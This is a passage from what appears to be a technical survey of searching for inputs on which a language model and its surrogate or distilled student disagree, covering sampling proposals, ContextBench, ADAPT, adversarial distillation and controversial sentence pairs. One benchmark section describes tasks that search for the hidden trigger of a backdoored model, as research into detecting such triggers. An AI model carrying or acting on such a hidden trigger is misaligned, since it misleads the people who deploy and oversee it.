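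The potential gain over independent draws is large. If one prompt in 10,000 has a divergence of 2.4 and the rest are near zero, such prompts make up 1.2% of q* at λ = 0.5 and 60% at λ = 0.25. But the search has to find one first. Until then, it accepts almost every proposal because the divergences are all near zero, and it explores p no faster than independent sampling would. The acceptance rule saves time only if prompts with a moderate divergence lead to those with a high one.

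*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the proposal can be almost anything that satisfies the mild conditions of aperiodicity, which rules out fixed cycles, and irreducibility. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) defines irreducibility to mean that the proposals can eventually reach any set of texts to which the target gives some probability. Reaching such a set can take far longer than any experiment.

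### Proposals that are cheap enough to use

Computing the exact conditional for one edit takes about 50,000 runs of a left-to-right model, because the model has to compute the probability of the whole prompt once for every token in the vocabulary. Other proposals take less compute, but most of them need a correction factor in the acceptance rule, in addition to the exponential.

| Proposal | Correction factor |
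|---|---|
| One token from p's exact conditional | 1 |
| Everything after a random cut, rewritten by p | old length ÷ new length |
| One token from p's prediction given only the preceding text | probability of the following text after the new token ÷ after the old token |
| One token from a masked model m | p(x′)·m(old token) ÷ [p(x)·m(new token)] |
| The whole prompt, rewritten by a prompted model | p(x′)·r(x given x′) ÷ [p(x)·r(x′ given x)] |

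Rewriting everything after a random cut gives the simplest usable rule, which both *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) derive. The rule includes a length ratio because a longer text has more places to cut. This ratio equals 1 if all prompts have the same length. *Sample, Don't Search* notes that the rule becomes more complicated if a model other than p writes the new ending.

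This proposal can in principle reach any prompt, because the cut can fall at the very beginning. But it rarely changes only an early word, such as a name at the start of a sentence, because p would have to regenerate all the later words exactly as they were. If p is restricted to its most likely tokens, a common way to make text cleaner, the proposal also cannot reach any prompt that contains an excluded token.

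Sampling a token from p's prediction at one position leaves the ending unchanged but ignores the words that follow. It may replace "closed" with "open" even if the next words are "for repairs". The correction factor penalises the poor fit. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) uses the same cancellation for diffusion models, which fill in the tokens of a text in varying order. The local probability of a token cancels, so acceptance depends only on how the old and new tokens differ in their estimated effect on the rest of the text.

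### Masked models and diffusion models

A masked model, such as Google's BERT (2018), is trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. A single run of the model gives a conditional distribution for one position, though this only approximates p's conditional distribution. *Mix and Match* (2022) uses BERT to propose tokens when generating text with chosen attributes.

Suppose BERT gives the old token a probability of 0.2 and the new one 0.4, and the new prompt is half as probable as the old one under p. The correction factor is then 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. If the edit lowers the divergence from 2.0 to 1.4, the factor reduces the acceptance probability from 30% to 7.5%. The factor takes no extra computation if p is M, because M has to run on the new prompt anyway.

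Without the correction, the samples no longer come from q*, and the masked model's predictions may not fit any consistent distribution. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives an example with two tokens, each either a or b. Given the second token, the first matches it 99% of the time. Given the first token, the second is a or b with equal probability. No joint distribution satisfies both conditions, because the first requires the tokens to depend on each other and the second requires them to be independent.

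Goyal and colleagues also tested the correction on machine translation, with a target distribution built from the masked model's own scores. Accepting every proposal gave translations with a BLEU score of 9 out of 100 (BLEU measures overlap with human translations), and the acceptance rule raised the score to about 25. But the rule rejected many proposals, and when the model wrote text freely, only 8% to 10% of steps produced a new, accepted text. Masking several tokens at once, and fewer as the search went on, raised that share to about 20%.

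Masked filling replaces a word in the current prompt with another that fits the context. Like plain EPO, it cannot change the prompt's length, and it will almost never take a step that temporarily makes the text worse. Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* with a search that should turn "How are you?" into Shakespearean English. The path to "How art thou?" goes through "How art you?", which the search would probably reject, and BERT is unlikely to suggest "art" in the first place. They also note that once the search has masked a name, BERT will rarely guess it again.

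Masking both words does not fully solve this problem. In the block proposals of Goyal and colleagues, the model predicts each masked token independently of the tokens it puts in the other gaps, so it could combine the "Bel" of "Belgrade" with the "reb" of "Zagreb".

Diffusion models fill the gaps over several steps, so later choices can take earlier ones into account, and the models can make coordinated changes within a prompt of fixed length. How well this works depends on their training. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open model whose developers had masked only the answers, not the prompts, when fine-tuning it for chat. When asked to fill 128 hidden tokens before a maths question, it filled most of the space with end-of-text markers. Fine-tuning with masks over the whole sequence largely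 fixed this. When the model filled in a grading prompt and then scored answers, the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.08 to 0.55.

### Rewriting by a prompted model

At every step, Forristal and colleagues asked Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following model from Google, to rewrite the whole sentence in a different style, then used a Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject the result. This proposal can change several words at once and alter the sentence's length.

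One test of the sampler used a target distribution that can also be sampled exactly, the paraphrases that LLaMA-7B gives for a 13-token sentence. After 10 rewrites, the samples matched the exact ones better on average than samples produced by 130 single-token edits with BERT. The rewrites therefore needed 13 times fewer runs of the target model. This count excludes the computation used by Flan-T5-XXL, which generates a whole sentence for each proposal.

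Building on earlier rewrites can work better than drawing rewrites independently, but it doesn't always. To make informal sentences formal, the method ran 10 chains of 10 rewrites each, and the baseline picked the best of 100 independent rewrites. The chains scored 0.504 on a combined measure of style, meaning and fluency, and the independent rewrites scored 0.408. For making formal sentences informal, the two were practically equal, with 0.382 for the chains and 0.385 for the independent rewrites.

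Flan-T5-XXL often returned the sentence unchanged, so Forristal and colleagues altered the acceptance rule to favour real edits. As a result, their sampler no longer has the algorithm's guarantee. This hardly matters for finding one example of a disagreement, but it matters a lot for estimating from the samples how common disagreements are.

Rewriting works best if the experimenter can describe the goal in words, as Forristal and colleagues acknowledge. It is easy to ask for text that sounds like Shakespeare, but nobody knows in advance what kind of sentence a transcoder gets wrong. A prompted model can produce variations on a known failure, but it will probably miss failures that have no obvious theme. It is also unlikely to produce typing errors or sentence fragments unless the experimenter asks for them.

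### ContextBench

ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, tests language-model proposals and gradients in combination. It has 715 tasks with texts of 10 to 100 tokens:

- In 205 tasks, the search has to activate a chosen feature of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B as strongly as possible.
- In 500 tasks, it has to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a different word becomes likely at the end. There are 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, and the main results use one target word per story.
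- In 10 tasks, it has to find the hidden trigger that makes a specially trained model behave abnormally.

The benchmark's fluency measure is a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. To check it, five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten sentences from 0 to 5, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. The sentences came in equal numbers from four methods, including GPT-4o and plain EPO, that differ widely in fluency. This makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the result is weaker evidence about small differences between similar sentences.

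Graham and colleagues extended EPO, the gradient-guided search from the previous section, in two ways. EPO-Assist works as follows:

1. Run EPO for 50 iterations.
2. Show GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by score in the feature tasks, and ask for new ones in natural language. Some should paraphrase the best prompts, and others should try out different guesses about what makes them work.
3. Trim or pad the new prompts to the required length and add them to the search.
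4. Continue with gradient-guided swaps, and repeat the process every 50 iterations.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the model that Fujinuma and Sakaguchi later found poor at filling in prompts:

1. Run EPO for 15 iterations.
2. Freeze the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most.
3. Freeze each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to give the sentence some anchor points.
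4. Mask everything else and let LLaDA fill the gaps.
5. Continue with EPO, and repeat every 15 iterations.

On average, LLaDA replaces 56% of the tokens, or about 20 in a prompt of 36. The frozen tokens give it more context than it had in Fujinuma and Sakaguchi's test, which may explain why it was still useful. Based on the reported timings, GPT-4o adds only about 13% to the running time and LLaDA about 3.5%.

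The published feature results cover the 102 Gemma features. Each percentage in the table is the share of features on which the row's method beat the column's method. The last column gives the mean activation relative to the strongest example from a text corpus.

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats plain EPO | Beats GPT-4o | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 92.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 3.79 |
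| EPO-Assist | 93.7% | 57.0% | 98.7% | 3.56 |
| Plain EPO | 92.4% | – | 97.3% | 3.11 |
| GCG | – | 6.3% | 82.1% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.9% | 2.7% | – | 0.45 |

The language models improved EPO only modestly. The 95% interval for EPO-Inpainting's win rate against plain EPO runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%. GPT-4o alone did badly, although it had a description of each feature and the strongest examples from the corpus. Some descriptions were wrong. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", which its description did not convey, and only the gradient-based searches revealed this.

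All three EPO methods far exceeded the corpus examples in ContextBench, but a scan slightly outperformed EPO in the experiment by Thompson and colleagues. The different fluency limits may explain much of this discrepancy, since Thompson and colleagues allowed a cross-entropy of up to 6 and ContextBench allows up to 9.

The order was reversed on the stories. GPT-4o alone beat plain EPO on 87.5% of them and beat EPO-Assist on 83.3%. Here it had the whole story and the target word, so it could reason about what to write. The GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist had the story and EPO's candidates but not the target word. EPO-Assist still beat plain EPO on 68.8% of stories. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, EPO-Assist wrote much more fluent text, with a mean cross-entropy of 5.4 instead of 8.5, but changed the prediction slightly less.

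Plain EPO produced the nonsense sentence for "rash" quoted earlier, despite its fluency penalty. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in eight and EPO-Assist in two.

The searches mostly failed on the hidden triggers. They occasionally found one-word triggers but never longer ones, because an incomplete trigger has no effect that the search could improve on. A surrogate might likewise fail only when several words occur together. Proposals that change many tokens at once could find such a combination, but only if the language model is reasonably likely to write it.

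### ADAPT

Graham and colleagues bring in a language model at intervals during a gradient search. The method of Cardoso and colleagues, ADAPT, uses one to write the starting prompts and then for about half of the edits. In their benchmark it worked like this:

1. Run three separate beam searches, starting from single tokens. Each step appends a likely token or inserts one in the middle.
2. Keep the ten best prompts, and record which search each came from.
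3. In each of 25 iterations, choose with equal probability between gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the language model's predictions.
4. Reserve two places for each of the three groups, and give the others to the prompts that improved most. This prevents the search from filling up with variants of one prompt.
5. Penalise high cross-entropy, with a weight that grows as the search goes on.

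Across 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6% and than BEAST on 84.0%. The comparison ignored fluency, which puts EPO at a disadvantage. Among the older methods, GCG was best in the early layers and BEAST was slightly better than GCG in the last ones.

Cardoso and colleagues also measured how informative the gradient is. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated 64 edits from the gradient's shortlist and 64 from the language model's predictions. Among the shortlisted edits that improved the prompt, high ranks were barely more common than low ones. High-ranked edits accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, though, so the gradient occasionally finds a very good swap. Many of the language model's successful edits had poor gradient estimates, and those the gradient ranked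 lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which a search guided only by the gradient would hardly ever try.

On 50 features, most of them hard, GCG did better in 62% of comparisons when it started from a prompt written by the language model instead of random tokens. Even runs from the same starting point often ended far apart.

In another test, Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG. Larger penalties lowered the activation. Three raters judged how easily they could recognise each feature's pattern in the prompts. A moderate penalty did not make the patterns easier to recognise, but the raters scored ADAPT's prompts clearly higher. They were not judging fluency, though, and ADAPT's prompts can lack it. One that it optimised for two features at once was "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits". A search that starts from fluent text can still produce text that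 isn't fluent if it selects only for activation.

### When proposals beat gradients

Proposals work better when the derivatives are uninformative, such as on ordinary text where M and S almost agree, or when errors come from transcoder features that are currently inactive. They are also easier to use with a distilled model that has its own tokenizer, because each model's tokenizer can encode the same proposed text. Under a strict fluency limit, proposals are the better choice if failures are common enough for the language model to produce text that triggers one by chance.

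Gradients do better than sampling when the failure depends on a word that the language model does not expect. If p gives that word a probability of one in a million, a sampler will propose it about once in a million attempts at that position, whereas a gradient might put it on a shortlist of 512. The resulting prompt can still be quite fluent. If the word replaces one with a surprise of 4 in a 12-token prompt, the cross-entropy rises by 0.8, not counting any effect on later words. A prompt at 3.7, the average that Thompson and colleagues measured, would rise to 4.5, which is still well within the range of ordinary text.

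The results by layer are weak evidence about which case is more typical. BEAST did best on features in the last layers, and the divergence depends on the models' outputs, which come just after those layers. Beam search might therefore be better at finding disagreements than one would expect from its overall results. But an activation is a single number from one model, whereas the divergence compares two models, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds there.

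In all of these methods, the proposal model stays fixed no matter how many disagreements the search finds. MATE-KD, a distillation method, instead trains its generator to write text on which the teacher and the student disagree.

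## Disagreement search used to train distilled models

In 2020, researchers trained networks to write text on which a teacher model and its distilled student disagree, in order to improve the student rather than to test it. A student that learns to imitate its teacher on a fixed collection of text gets no correction on inputs outside that collection, so the researchers generated inputs on which the student was still wrong. The idea came from image recognition, where Micaelli and Storkey had trained an image generator this way in 2019.

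Let θ be the student's parameters and φ the parameters of a generator G that writes text. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G_\phi}\left[D_\theta(x)\right]$$

where D_θ(x) is the divergence between the teacher and the current student. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze both models and update the generator so that its text produces a higher divergence.
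2. Freeze the generator and train the student to match the teacher on the generated text, usually mixed with ordinary text.

The searches described so far keep M and S fixed and improve prompts individually. Here the algorithm instead trains a generator, which can then write any number of prompts with little further computation. The disagreements to be found also change during training, because the student learns from each batch.

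The language studies from 2020 to 2022 used text classifiers, which output probabilities for a few labels, such as positive and negative, so their D(x) compares label probabilities, not next-token distributions.

### Zero-shot distillation

In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing*, Rashid, Lioutas and colleagues (2020) wanted to distil a classifier without access to its training data, which might be private. Their teacher was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, and their student had 11 million. They tested the method on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

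They replaced the missing data with sentences from Wikipedia, which they adapted to each task with simple rules. In the MNLI task, for example, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, they paired random sentences with either slightly altered copies or unrelated sentences, and the teacher supplied the label probabilities.

The generator turns random noise into a sequence of tokens. Rashid and colleagues warn that maximising divergence alone can produce degenerate text that is useless for training. They therefore first trained the generator to imitate the Wikipedia text, and during the loop they added a term that penalises departures from that text, much as a fluency penalty would. The student trained on both the generated text, with a weight of 0.2, and the Wikipedia text, with a weight of 0.8.

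Without these two safeguards, the generator repeated common tokens, and the student reached only 56.3% on MNLI, below the 62.5% it reached with Wikipedia text alone. With the safeguards, the student reached 65.1%.

Even then, the generator did not write sentences. One sample begins "however in and was entertainment service asked of their rebellious". This is probably because the penalty compares the generator's output with a Wikipedia sentence unrelated to the noise. The generator can keep the penalty fairly low by matching word frequencies, without learning any grammar.

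The generated pairs still helped train the student, even though they were nonsense. The Wikipedia pairs were often near-copies, which could teach the student to judge by shared words, whereas the generated pairs rarely shared any. The results for the three MNLI labels suggest that this difference is why the generated pairs helped. Adding them raised the student's score for "neutral" from 67.2 to 73.2 and for "entailment" from 51.6 to 57.8, but lowered its score for "contradiction" from 68.6 to 65.3.

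Across the six tasks, generated text improved the score by 0.8 to 2.6 points. But those students trained on twice as much text as the baseline, because the generated examples were added to the Wikipedia ones. With the same total amount of text, half of it generated, the gains were 0.1 to 1.7 points.

### MATE-KD

*MATE-KD* (Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh, 2021) stays closer to real text by altering training sentences instead of writing new ones. It hides each token of a sentence with a probability of 30%, and a pretrained masked model, which serves as the generator, fills the gaps. The loop trains the generator to choose words that raise the divergence. This method also keeps the inputs near those the teacher was trained on, which matters because the teacher's outputs on very different text may not be worth copying.

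Training the generator requires a gradient, but choosing a word is a discrete step that has none. MATE-KD uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation. Suppose the masked model gives token j a probability π_j. The algorithm adds random noise g_j from a Gumbel distribution to each log-probability and computes

$$y_j=\frac{e^{(\ln\pi_j+g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\ln\pi_k+g_k)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a temperature. The token with the largest y_j is an exact random draw from the masked model's distribution. In the forward pass, the algorithm inserts this token, so the teacher and the student read real text. In the backward pass, it acts as if it had inserted the mixture y.

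For example, suppose the candidates are "good" with probability 0.6 and "bad" with probability 0.4, the noise is 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and τ is 1. Then y is 0.40 for "good" and 0.60 for "bad". Both models receive "bad" as input, but the gradient also estimates how "good" would have changed the divergence. Like the swap estimates in gradient-guided search, this estimate can be wrong when words have very different embeddings.

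Rashid and colleagues present the method as needing only the teacher's outputs. But the full gradient of the divergence also passes through the teacher, so someone with access only to the outputs would have to omit that part of the gradient.

The generator gets 10 updates for every 100 the student gets. The student's loss gives equal weight to the true labels of the original sentences, the teacher's outputs on those sentences and the teacher's outputs on the altered ones. The generator may change a sentence's meaning because the teacher provides the target for the altered text. In one film review, it changed "surprisingly faithful remake" to "surprisingly terrible remake".

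The main experiment distilled RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, into a six-layer student with 82 million. The student averaged 82.6 on GLUE's development data, compared with 80.8 for a student trained by ordinary distillation and 85.3 for the teacher. On the hidden test data, it scored 80.9, compared with 78.9 for ordinary distillation.

Another baseline, FreeLB, perturbs the student's word embeddings to raise the student's loss, without considering the teacher. Adding FreeLB to distillation gave a score of 80.1, slightly worse than distillation alone. This suggests the benefit of MATE-KD does not come from difficult inputs in general.

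Rashid and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what the search itself contributed. SST-2 is the task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, QQP is the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE is a smaller task similar to MNLI.

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MATE-KD | 94.1 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| Masked model fills the gaps but is not trained to raise the divergence | 93.1 | 91.8 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
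| No altered text | 92.5 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 71.1 |

Altered text improved the average score on these tasks by 1.9 points. With an untrained generator the improvement was 1.2 points, so about two thirds of the gain came from ordinary masked filling, with no search for disagreement. The table has no error bars, so the smallest differences mean little.

The share of hidden tokens controls how far the text can move from the original. On MNLI, the student's accuracy was 85.4% with 10% of tokens hidden, peaked at 85.8% with 30% and fell to 84.6% with 50%. On RTE, the best share was 40%. These figures measure how useful the text was for training, not how divergence varied with the number of words the search could change.

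Rashid and colleagues print a few selected samples but do not measure fluency. Some read well, such as a review whose only important change is from a director's "previous films" to "previous mistakes", but another ends with "Federal appeals punished me". For future work, they suggest filtering the generated sentences by semantic quality.

### Disagreement in the intermediate layers

MATE-KD's generator looks only at the models' outputs. Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *CILDA*, added a term for their internal states. For each text in a batch, they join the vectors from all of a model's layers and project the result to 128 numbers. Call the projection a_k for the teacher and b_k for the student on text k. The added term is

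$$L_k=-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(a_k,b_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(a_k,b_j)/\tau}}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity and j runs over the texts in the batch. L_k is low if the teacher's state on text k is closer to the student's state on the same text than to its states on other texts. The generator tries to raise both this term and the output divergence.

CILDA averaged 84.5 on the GLUE test data, compared with 83.9 for MATE-KD using the same teacher and student. It also scored higher on PAWS, a collection of deliberately misleading sentence pairs, with 40.5 compared with 38.3. The student's training on generated text also appears to include the internal term, so the comparison does not isolate the term's effect on the generator.

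This kind of search could be useful for interpretable surrogates because it might find prompts on which the surrogate and M give the same output from different internal states. The comparison would be easier with a replacement model than it was for CILDA, because a replacement model has the same number of layers and the same residual stream width as M. An experimenter could therefore compare the two layer by layer without a learned projection.

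### A better student and a more faithful one

If a student improves after training on generated disagreements, those disagreements probably contained information that the original text lacked. However, these studies mostly measure the student's accuracy rather than its agreement with the teacher. In a second MATE-KD experiment, the student's average score was 83.3 and the teacher's was 82.9. This is a success for a compressed model, but a surrogate that gives right answers where M gives wrong ones misrepresents M. Including the true labels in the loss makes such differences more likely.

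Haidar and colleagues did compare outputs directly. Of the four distillation methods they compared, CILDA produced the student that diverged least from the teacher on the development data of the GLUE tasks they tested, and ordinary distillation produced the one that diverged most. But these divergences are averages over ordinary test examples, so we can infer little from them about the worst case.

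None of the three studies reports the largest divergence that a search could still find after training. To measure it, an experimenter would need to freeze the student and run a different search from the one used in training, ideally with the same amount of computation before and after retraining. The student has already learned from the training generator's text, so a low divergence on that text may only mean that the student has learned to handle that generator.

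### Distilling current language models

*Prompting to Distill* (2022) used reinforcement learning and the discrepancy between teacher and student to generate text for distilling classifiers. More recent work applies related ideas to models that generate free text, though "adversarial" in a title does not always mean a search for prompts. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), the student is trained against a network that judges its responses, and the prompts come from a fixed dataset.

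Other methods create new prompts but don't use KL divergence to choose them. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis, describes Lion, a small open model that learns from a proprietary one with the help of newly generated hard examples. In *AKD* (Oulkadda and Perez, 2025), the teacher writes coding exercises that target the student's weaknesses. Training rewards the teacher's solution over the student's, and the margin M(x) between the two rewards indicates how well the student has learned exercise x. The next round selects exercises with probability proportional to e^(−M(x)), so an exercise with a margin of 0 is about seven times as likely to be selected as one with a margin of 2.

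The teacher then writes new exercises based on the selected ones. Asking only for similar exercises produced a small, repetitive set, so Oulkadda and Perez also asked for slightly harder versions, unexpected variations and exercises that look simple but aren't.

*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement using the models' next-token distributions. Its generator starts as a copy of the student and learns to write questions through reinforcement learning. The student answers each question, and the teacher computes its next-token distribution at every position of that answer. The method therefore measures disagreement along the whole answer, while D(x) measures it only immediately after the prompt.

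Position t of the answer gets the score

$$s_t=\min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{ref}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

Here δ_t is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, computed on the tokens that either model ranks among its top 16. The scale δ_ref is the 95th percentile of these divergences on questions from the untrained generator. The factor ω_t is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's top 16 tokens. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the square root of the answer's length, with penalties for long answers and repetitive questions.

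The reward includes the factor ω_t because a large divergence can come from tokens to which the student assigns little probability, and the distillation method trains the student only on its own top 16 tokens. This makes sense for training but not for an audit. Suppose δ_ref is 1. A position with δ_t = 1 and ω_t = 0.9 scores 0.9, while one with δ_t = 6 and ω_t = 0.1 scores only 0.1. The second position is a much worse failure of fidelity, because the student's top 16 tokens miss most of the teacher's probability mass, but the reward would steer the generator away from it.

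In the mathematics experiments, Sun and colleagues distilled three students, each with a different teacher, and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Questions used for distillation | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 25.7 | 38.8 | 58.1 |
| Written by the untrained generator | 41.1 | 48.2 | 60.8 |
| Real questions | 43.0 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
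| The 20% of real questions with the highest divergence | 44.1 | 48.6 | 62.3 |
| Written by the trained generator | 46.2 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Teacher's own score | 48.4 | 51.7 | 66.0 |

Training the generator helped in all three cases. Selecting the most divergent real questions, which amounts to a scan, helped one student but left the other two worse than training on unfiltered questions did. Raw divergence therefore seems to be an unreliable way to choose existing questions for training.

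Another experiment by Sun and colleagues is more relevant to fidelity. For each of 1,500 real questions, they started from the original student, gave it one training update on that question, and measured how much its divergence from the teacher fell on a separate, fixed set of questions. The fall tended to be larger when the average divergence on the training question was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was still 0.39 after controlling for answer length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty. Training on disagreements can therefore make a student more faithful on other questions, at least on average.

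Repeating the process brought little further benefit. With Qwen3-4B as the student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the first round raised the student's average accuracy on three coding benchmarks from 29.0% to 40.5%. Two more rounds raised it only to 41.0%, so progress stalled while the student was still far below the teacher's 55.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that questions with both high divergence and high ω_t may become harder to find, but they did not test this.

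The generated questions seem much more natural than the text from 2020. One example is a short problem about arranging letters with B and S kept together. The student counts three items instead of four, and the teacher and student diverged more on this answer than on the one to a longer geometry problem from the real collection. The generator is a language model, and filters remove incomplete, repetitive or badly formatted questions, but Sun and colleagues do not score fluency.

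### Retraining transcoders

No published method appears to train transcoders on text generated to make the replacement model disagree with M. Transcoders are usually trained on a fixed collection of text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens of web text, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used the same amount of text from the original model's training data.

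Some recent work trains interpretable components on output divergence, which is the second step of the minimax loop without the generator. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* found that fine-tuning transcoders on KL divergence can improve performance when the transcoders replace the original component. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly fine-tunes sparse autoencoders, but only on the last 25 million training tokens. It keeps the reconstruction error in the loss and rescales the KL term to the same size. Training on KL alone tends to make reconstruction worse, because different internal activations can lead to the same output.

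An experimenter could use the same combined loss on prompts from a disagreement search, but the result would depend on the inputs the transcoders were trained on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes training on clean inputs, taken from M, from training on inputs that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A disagreement search runs the full replacement model, where errors accumulate, so retraining on clean inputs might not repair the failures the search finds.

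Retraining could also make the surrogate look better than it is. If an experimenter trains on the same few hundred disagreement prompts many times, the transcoders could memorise them, as the one in Olah's toy model memorised a repeated vector. The replacement model would then match M on those prompts without having learned how M processes them. Mixing in ordinary text and using many different disagreements would reduce the risk. The experimenter could also search again to see whether similar prompts still cause failures, and check whether the features that changed during retraining respond to anything besides the retraining prompts.

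## Disagreement search used to compare fixed models

Engineers who compress neural networks and scientists who compare language models with human readers have also searched for inputs on which two models disagree. Their searches leave both models unchanged, unlike the generators used in distillation. Someone who checks a finished surrogate is also comparing two fixed models.

### Fooling one model and separating two

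When M and S are image classifiers, attacking M with well-tested methods and then running S on the results finds few disagreements. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, compared classifiers with compressed versions that have fewer or less precise parameters. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, cite their finding that only 18 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits that attack algorithms had altered to mislead a classifier made a model and its compressed version give different labels.

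Unaltered images did almost as well. Among 10,000 test images, Tian and colleagues counted 9 disagreements for one compressed digit classifier and 5 for another.

A simplified case shows why attacks are so inefficient here. Suppose both classifiers compute the same score for an image. The original labels it a 9 if the score is above 0 and a 4 otherwise, while the compressed version uses a threshold of 0.02. An attack that raises the score of a 4 from −1 to 0.5 fools both. The two disagree only between 0 and 0.02, and the attack's objective doesn't make it stop there. The better S imitates M, the narrower this gap becomes, and the more likely an input that fools M is to fool S too.

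A search for disagreement therefore has to score both models. Tian and colleagues built one that repeatedly alters an image, favouring alterations that increase the difference between the two models' outputs and those that produce a new pair of outputs. On 21 pairs of models, it found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 25 queries on average. An older method, DiffChaser, needed more than 3,600. DiffChaser scores an image by how close one model's scores for its top labels are, which does not measure the difference between two models. Its query count is also high because it tests a large pool of images at every step.

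So the search could easily reach a disagreement from every starting image, even though disagreements were very rare in the test set. This does not show whether the altered images still look real. Aghababaeyan and colleagues address that question by searching only among the outputs of a network trained to generate realistic images, much as a text search can draw its candidates from a language model. In the same testing time, their method found about four times as many disagreements as one that alters existing images, and more of its images were valid.

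### Controversial sentence pairs

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) ran such a search in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* to find which of nine language models best predicts how likely people judge a sentence to be. Two were tables of how often sequences of two or three words occur (2-gram and 3-gram). Two were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word (RNN and LSTM). The other five were transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2).

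The search was for controversial sentence pairs, in which one model gives the first sentence a higher probability and another model gives the second a higher probability. Every sentence had eight words from a shared vocabulary of 29,157 words. Then 100 native English speakers judged the pairs, with ten people choosing which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter.

Random pairs of sentences from Reddit, an internet forum, did little to distinguish the models, which mostly preferred the same sentence. None predicted the human choices significantly better than the others. Golan and colleagues then searched a corpus for pairs in which each sentence had an above-median probability under one model, to keep it fluent, and as low a rank as possible under the other. One such pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2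 strongly preferred the second sentence and ELECTRA the first. All ten people agreed with ELECTRA.

To go beyond existing text, they edited natural sentences. Let n be the starting sentence, M the model that should accept the edited sentence s, and S the model that should reject it. The search solves

$$\min_s\;\ln P_S(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ln P_M(s)\ge\ln P_M(n)$$

Because all sentences have eight words, the constraint is a limit on M's average surprise per word, set at the level of the starting sentence. The search goes as follows:

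1. Pick one of the eight positions. Every position gets a turn before any gets another.
2. Look through the vocabulary for the word that lowers S's probability the most without violating the constraint.
3. Make the replacement if it lowers S's probability, and stop after eight failed attempts in a row.

The search uses no gradients. For the fastest models, it tries all 29,157 words as replacements. For GPT-2, it tries only words with a log-probability of at least −10 given the preceding text. For the four other transformers, it predicts the best replacement from how well each word fits the gap, then checks that replacement exactly.

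The search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", to which ELECTRA assigns a lower probability and GPT-2 a slightly higher one. With the models' roles reversed, it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Golan and colleagues ran the search from 100 natural sentences for each of the 36 pairs of models. They kept ten highly controversial results per pair, spread evenly across common and uncommon starting sentences.

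They compared each model's accuracy with a human benchmark, the accuracy of predicting one participant's choices from the other nine people's.

| Sentences in each pair | Near-unanimous human choice (at least 9 of 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two random natural sentences | 52.2% | No significant differences between models |
| Two natural sentences, controversial | 36.6% | Six of nine models below the benchmark |
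| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% | All except GPT-2 below the benchmark |
| A natural sentence and its synthetic version | 67.6% | All nine models right less than half the time |

The synthetic pairs separated the models more sharply than the natural pairs did. On the synthetic pairs, the RNN and the two frequency tables predicted human choices worse than chance.

### What a fluency limit let through

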